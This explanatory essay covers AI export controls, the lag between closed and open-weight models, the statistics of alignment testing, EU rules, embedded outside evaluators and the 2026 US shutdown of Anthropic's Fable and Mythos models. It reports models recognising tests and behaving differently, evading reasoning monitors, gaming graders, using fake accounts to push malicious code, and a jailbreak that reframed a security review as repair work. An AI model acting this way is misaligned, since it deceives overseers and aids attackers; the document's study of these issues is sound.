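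That last provision could prove the most important, because even simplified licensing might require a Chinese developer to get approval before publishing a new model's weights. Chinese companies currently publish the best open-weight models, so if Beijing began refusing or delaying approvals, it would slow the spread of downloadable models more than anything on the American control list. The draft gives no sign that Beijing intends to do this, and cheap open models have benefited Chinese industry.

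### Restriction by the developer

A developer can also restrict its own model. From April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected defenders instead of putting it on general sale. Models like it can find previously unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. The hope is that maintainers of important software will find and fix its flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

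A developer can restrict access this way without a statute or a legal definition of an export. It can also treat two customers in the same city differently, which a border control cannot do. The practice is spreading, partly under government pressure. In June another developer released new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

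Such restraint is weak because it binds only the company that adopts it. If a competitor sells an equally capable model the following month, the cautious company has given up revenue for one month of protection. Selective release also lets a private company decide whose systems get attention first. A small hospital outside the chosen group benefits when a member fixes software they both use, but nobody is checking the hospital's own ageing equipment.

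### Do the chip controls work?

Chinese companies get access to restricted chips in two ways that people often confuse. Smugglers bring the chips into China, and Chinese companies use them in foreign data centres, which US export rules mostly did not restrict until November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) mentions an investigation into a firm over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. It also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Technopolis is a small outlet and does not describe those signs, so the claim needs confirmation. Even if the claim is right, it does not prove smuggling, because the training may have happened in data centres outside China, as Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says in the same article.

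Distillation transfers capability without moving any chips, and export law barely covers it. Under the Bureau's traditional interpretation, someone who only sends questions to a model and reads the answers has not received an export. That leaves developers to find and block the accounts involved. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, which shows that copiers can collect a large volume of answers before anyone stops them.

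The best argument that the controls work is the trouble Chinese companies take to get around them. They would have little reason to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful, and Moonshot might face delays without overseas compute. Technopolis reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, which gives some idea of how much computing the old rules let through. A thousand smuggled chips are too few for a frontier cluster, and a larger smuggling operation is easier to notice.

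The controls may also cost American companies less than opponents of the controls feared. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that a backlog of orders for newer chips would keep the new rule from hurting its overall revenue. As long as demand exceeds supply, chips that can't be sold to one buyer can be sold to another. Winter-Levy noted in 2024 that China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself, so it was unlikely to supply countries that the United States turned away. But he warned that this might not last.

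The main evidence that the controls leak is that, after four years of them, the best open-weight model in the world is Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that this model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026. Each version of the rules has also left a loophole, first for chips with slower links in 2022 and then for foreign data centres.

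Critics add that US pressure gives China a reason to build its own industry. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing turned away most H200s because it would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep depending on better American ones. Winter-Levy reports that opponents of the controls cite commercial satellites, where US restrictions may have helped foreign competitors grow.

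Both cases can be right, because controls can slow Chinese developers without keeping them far behind. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. The three-month lag is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because it compares downloadable models with closed ones, not China with the United States. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though the controls don't limit how many chips Amazon can buy. So the lag also depends on which models companies choose to publish. The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more awkward to get in China, but the size of their effect on Chinese models is unknown.

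### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

How much a leak matters depends on what the restriction is for. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two targets a policy might have. A frontier target is whatever the best systems are at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage.

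Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching a level of capability that someone has already reached rapidly gets cheaper. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Chip controls are reasonably well suited to limiting who can train frontier models, because training one may take a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, and few organisations can assemble that many unnoticed. The same controls are useless against someone using eight chips at home. The risk of misuse mostly depends on a model reaching a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help make smallpox remains dangerous after a better one comes out.

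Toner compares this with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb in which the amount of uranium needed keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors only have to watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the inspections become more intrusive and catch less. Real bombs never became that easy to make, which is one reason nuclear nonproliferation is a misleading model for AI.

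This is a serious problem for the three pillars that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because they want to keep terrorists away from dangerous capabilities indefinitely. One possible reply is that the frontier still matters most, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with last year's. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of a defence.

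The practical disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, would be satisfied with delaying open releases by a year or two, stopping China from stealing American models and giving defenders a head start. She supports such limited delays herself. She treats loss of control separately and is much less confident that adaptation would work there, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are.

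### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company releases a closed model that is the first able to break into the control systems of an ordinary power station. If open-weight models lag by about three months, Raschka's overall figure, anyone could download an equivalent by around 1 April. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) found a longer lag for hacking, which would move the date to between 1 July and 1 August.

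Epoch's figure is the better guide here because it measures the lag in hacking. But it dates from mid-October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind Raschka's estimate, on 4 November, so the lag may have shrunk since.

Neither number shows exactly when an attack becomes possible, partly because benchmarks are simpler than real power stations. Large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so a well-funded gang will be able to use one before someone with little money can. Someone who jailbreaks the closed model on the day of its release doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model, although the developer may notice and close the account.

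Early access gives defenders more time. If the developer had given this model to power companies on 1 November 2026, they would have had five months before a downloadable equivalent appeared, going by the overall lag, or eight to nine months going by the hacking lag. Postponing the public release is less certain to help, because it delays the downloadable equivalent only if rivals learn from the released model, for example by distilling it, rather than making the same progress independently.

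### What defenders can do in that time

A few months are enough for some kinds of defence. A browser maker can use the new model to find flaws in its own code, fix them and send the update to most users within weeks. A power company is slower, because it may have to test a fix on old equipment and wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Toner suggests a large programme to warn operators of critical infrastructure and help them rework their security. She also wants new AI abilities built into widely used defensive software before attackers get them, and she wants plans for recovering from attacks that succeed.

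For biology, Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding systems that detect outbreaks. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. Some would be hard to complete within a buffer of three to seven months. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. The broad-spectrum antivirals and universal flu vaccine that she wants will take much longer.

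Defenders can gain time by starting before a dangerous capability arrives, so Toner values better forecasting as well as slower spread. She praises the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Once such trials show that a dangerous ability is close, governments can begin to prepare before a finished model demonstrates it. She believed that this point had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens.

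There would be no buffer if, for example, somebody discovered a technique that made existing open-weight models much better at hacking. The models would already be on thousands of computers, and attackers could use the technique as soon as they learned of it.

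## What would it take to show that a model behaves as intended?

Export controls and selective release affect who gets a model. To regulate how the model behaves, a government needs a requirement that somebody can check. The European limit on diesel exhaust, for example, applies to a measurable property, a car's nitrogen oxide emissions, and sets a threshold of 80 milligrams per kilometre. Competent, approved laboratories measure the emissions in a test where every car follows the same pattern of speeds.

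All four parts are difficult for alignment. Nobody can directly measure whether a system pursues what its developers intend, so developers measure proxies, such as how often a model lies about its work. The tests are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, adds that good benchmark scores may only mean that a model learned to beat the benchmark during training.

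Setting a threshold is hard because alignment failures differ so much in seriousness. Failing to mention a missing file in 1 of 1,000 tasks is a nuisance, but sabotaging the developer's security even once could cause a disaster. Few competent assessors work outside AI companies, and until recently most of those lacked the access they needed.

### Refusals and honesty

Refusals are fairly easy to measure. A tester sends the model a thousand requests for help with weapons or hacking and counts how many it answers. The tester can add known jailbreaks and pay people to invent new ones. The result covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Even with a proposed scale for jailbreak severity, officials would have to decide what level is unacceptable. But an expert can recognize a failure by reading the answer, and a tester posing as a criminal can use the same methods a criminal would.

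It is much harder to establish whether a model will deceive people when nobody is watching, because testing a model means watching it. A tester can tell the model that it is unobserved, but the model may still act as if it is being watched. If it then behaves well, it may be honest, or it may behave well only when it might be observed. Bad behaviour is more informative, since one clear case proves that the model will deceive in at least some circumstances. Tests can therefore refute a claim of alignment much more easily than confirm it.

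### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a company wants to claim that its model falsifies records in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent when

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 trials without a failure let the company claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass all those trials at most 5 per cent of the time. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million. If the testers see a single failure, the number needed for the original claim rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

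It is much easier to test a model on 30,000 short questions than on 30,000 jobs that each occupy an agent for days. AISI's July tests of hacking ability consisted of 122 attempts. Even if every attempt had passed without incident, the tests would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 1 in 41.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each gives 30,000 results, but if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, they provide little more information than 300 results would. The company could then claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a model that performs ten million tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day.

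The most doubtful assumption is that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Suppose a model falsifies records in 1 in 1,000 tasks, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, only about 300 of the 30,000 trials can reveal the falsification. The company then has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures and announcing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the rate in real use is 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, running more of them will not help.

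### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it.

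Current models recognise many tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on its testing of the model, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but the same score is weaker evidence if the model more often knows it is taking a test. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so relying on that reasoning as a check is riskier.

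A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed such a change. Apollo also found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so the model has a reason to learn what the grader rewards, as the Hugging Face agents tried to do.

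This makes better test results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Either could produce good test scores, but only better training would give users much reason to expect good behavior outside the tests.

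Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that thinks a target is imaginary may attack it as part of the exercise. Anthropic reports that in the four earlier Claude break-ins, the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation. So when a model recognizes a test, the results may exaggerate the danger or hide it, and the tester often cannot tell which.

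Evidence from ordinary use avoids much of this problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, which it thought the model's awareness of testing might have weakened. METR based its own confidence in the model partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. But a record of safe use is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. If a monitor catches only half of the failures, a company needs twice as many tasks with no detected failure to make the same claim.

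Anthropic's search for past break-ins shows how easily such a check can go wrong. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. For a later, wider search, Anthropic used a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts and then had Claude review them. This search found no further cases as serious, but its reliability depends partly on how well a Claude model judges the conduct of other Claude models.

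### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most developed legal duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, a company that puts such a model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-weight models.

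The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

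The compute threshold is a rough substitute for what regulators care about. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when it could already be stolen or misused. They know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so a rule can require a risk assessment at that point. The threshold also spares small companies. Belfield described 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, as an emerging international norm that was meant to rise over time.

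A large amount of compute suggests that a model is capable, but not that it is misaligned. A regulator can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but someone still has to examine them. The threshold may also miss a small model that has gained a large model's abilities through distillation.

In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice explaining how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and most of the leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it. The Code's safety chapter requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, along with risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to consider whether a model tends to deceive, seek power or resist changes to its goals.

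A company that signs the Code has to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, test its models and send the EU's AI Office a report. In most cases it should also bring in independent evaluators. But the company proposes the risk levels itself, and the Code sets no maximum rate of deception for a model.

### Standards bodies and testing institutes

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI. A company can be certified as having suitable policies, assigning responsibility for risks and reviewing its own performance. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a certified company's model may still deceive people.

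The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also published in 2023, advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but leaves them to choose the measurements and decide what results are good enough. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. They missed their original deadlines, and the EU has since postponed those rules. This work mainly concerns products in particular settings and would not establish whether a frontier model is secretly working against its developer.

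Governments also have testing institutes, such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST. These have more expertise than most regulators, but AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. In July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government was negotiating benchmarks and timelines for releases, as well as rules on who would get access at home and abroad. A government could regulate releases without having any test of alignment.

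### Rules about process and rules about behaviour

Almost all of these requirements concern process, such as whether a company must write a plan, run tests, report incidents or allow outside review. A rule about behaviour would limit what the model may do, for example by forbidding a developer to release a model that falsifies records in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

Officials can already check whether a company has followed process rules, such as a requirement to report incidents on time. These rules also generate evidence that nobody would otherwise collect. But a company can follow them all conscientiously and still release a misaligned model. Behaviour rules address the harm more directly, but they give developers a reason to train models for the official test, which brings back the problem of models that behave differently outside it.

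Leading companies have their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These describe dangerous levels of capability and the protections the company plans to have in place when a model reaches them. They can be more specific than any current law, but a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) announced updated thresholds for two of the dangers it then assessed, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons.

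*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over such changes. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. He also complained that a separate "compliance framework" had no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the changes were needed for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a threshold written two years ago may measure the wrong thing today, but outsiders cannot rely on a limit that the company can move as it approaches it.

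### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page August report, which covers February to July 2026, is a serious attempt to argue publicly that a company's models are safe enough. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The models assessed included Mythos 5 and an internal model identified only as Model 2.

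The argument about misalignment has several layers, so it may still hold if one of them fails. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Some misalignment might appear only in particular situations, but Anthropic expects monitoring and other barriers to stop most of the resulting catastrophic harm. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

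In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the report's internal version, without the wider access that METR's staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR made small changes that did not affect its conclusions.

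The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan undetected is fairly safe whatever its goals, but this argument weakens as models become more capable. Limited capabilities also don't show that Anthropic succeeded in giving the models the goals it intended.

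Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This criticism is more damaging than a disagreement about the rating, because a method that would produce a "low" rating either way gives little evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

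The reviewers accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it because they had their own reasons for the rating. They judged how dangerous the July models were separately from whether Anthropic could show it. An official deciding whether to allow the next model needs a good answer to the second question, since limited capability will not keep models safe indefinitely.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. A threshold will not work well as a legal requirement if experts with extensive access to a company's private data can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

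### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive mainly finished models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. Part of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and evaluators cannot learn about those procedures by questioning the model alone.

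METR tried a broader approach early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment. In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and the arrangements that followed differ considerably.

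| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records from training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and employees' remarks need its confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
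| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from the largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff can use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. The other evaluators Anthropic works with get less access and narrower rights to publish.

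OpenAI's arrangement gives each assessor a narrower job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and delays before publication. The non-profit laboratory Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

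The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from such a model. If Transluce found a similar problem, it could include it in the full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but could not tell the public. The board might act on the finding, but other developers would not learn from it and governments might never hear of it.

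Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they let the company withhold much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. But much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most like to check.

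This is why Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could dispute the conclusions, and everyone could see which assessors were good. Publication can do harm when the same details would help a rival build a more capable model or help a criminal get past a safeguard. A company can also use that risk as an excuse to withhold evidence, and an outsider who has not seen the redacted passages cannot easily tell whether it is doing so.

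Assessors disagree about how to use their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Cotra thinks most current claims are too vague for that, and that assessors should first gather evidence as scientists would in a young field. Anthropic's report supports her view, since it is hard to imagine a finding that would disprove a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". But some claims are more specific. For example, Apollo will examine the claim that models at OpenAI have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single well-documented attempt would refute.

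Critics doubt that assessors who depend on a company's goodwill can hold it to account. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government examiner over an unwelcome finding. Gyges adds that many METR staff who deal with Anthropic might have to step aside if they were subject to the independence rules that accountants follow.

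Some of the new terms do address independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce will also document its working conditions under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. A standard for how assessors work is easier to write than one for the alignment they are trying to assess, because anyone can check who paid them, what they asked to see and what the company refused.

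## What happened when the United States used export controls over a model's safeguards?

In June 2026 the US government decided that the safeguards on a new Anthropic model were too weak. No federal law set a standard for such safeguards, so the government used export controls. Anthropic responded by switching the model off for all users worldwide, and it stayed off for 18 days.

Anthropic had released the model on 9 June under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described Claude Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers". Only selected defenders in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The classifiers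 did much to keep those abilities from Fable's ordinary customers.

### From release to shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak of Fable that Amazon's researchers had found. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government may have prompted Amazon's call. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

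Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In all three accounts, Anthropic did not take Fable down voluntarily.

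At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

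Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the order altogether.

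### The legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

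Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fit the order easily. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies.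 Kessler, the Bureau's head, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Treating remote access as an export was the more novel step, and it contradicted the Bureau's long-standing advice. The House had voted in January to give the Bureau authority over remote access, but Lutnick assumed in his letter that the Bureau already had it.

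*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) nevertheless finds the legal basis plausible and considers what the order might control. The weights are clearly technology, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Some of the model's answers might also count, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers, so the legal argument depends partly on how good the safeguards were.

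The government could also argue that access amounts to releasing the technology, because a user might copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, counts as a deemed export. Giving the same person the object code, which the computer runs, does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The comparison helps Anthropic less if distilling a model is easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic has complained of rivals distilling Claude.

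Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable in its product and sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether remote access to a model is an export, so the government can argue again that it is.

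### How serious was the flaw?

The public knows Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave Fable code containing security flaws, some of them planted for the test. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. It then took them several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this kind of help exactly what defenders need from a model. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*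 that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could write such code too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, did not mention the exploit code and described only the discovery of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

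Sacks thought it absurd to call a bypass minor if it could make a cyberweapon usable. An administration official told Axios that Mythos was more dangerous than other models on the market, which would explain why the government left those alone. This is the government's better argument, because Amazon's researchers showed that they could get past the filter, and others might obtain something worse than they did. Anthropic replies that the technique unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that allows a wide range of harmful uses.

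The government may have had another reason to act. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. It is unclear how the group would have got in or how the White House learned of it, and Anthropic says that officials never raised the matter during the dispute. The suspicion is plausible, since Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders had reached the restricted model in April using information from a data breach.

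Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments. But the public case for the government's view consists mostly of statements by Sacks and unnamed officials.

The detailed comparison with weaker models comes only from Anthropic, which had a stake in the result. By 15 June, about 100 security professionals had backed its general point in an open letter, writing that several other models could review code in a similar way. Most of them had not read Amazon's report, so they were judging what such models can do in general. The evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained, but it does not show how much more a determined attacker could have got.

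### The new classifier and the promises

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the answers it misses may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests to Fable go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

The figure applies to one technique, and a different wording might get past the safeguards more often. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic monitors accounts, so it might notice such a person before they succeeded.

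Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that assessment covered the old safeguards, CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards that another part of its department had just treated as a threat to national security. But Anthropic is the public source for both this assessment and the 99 per cent figure.

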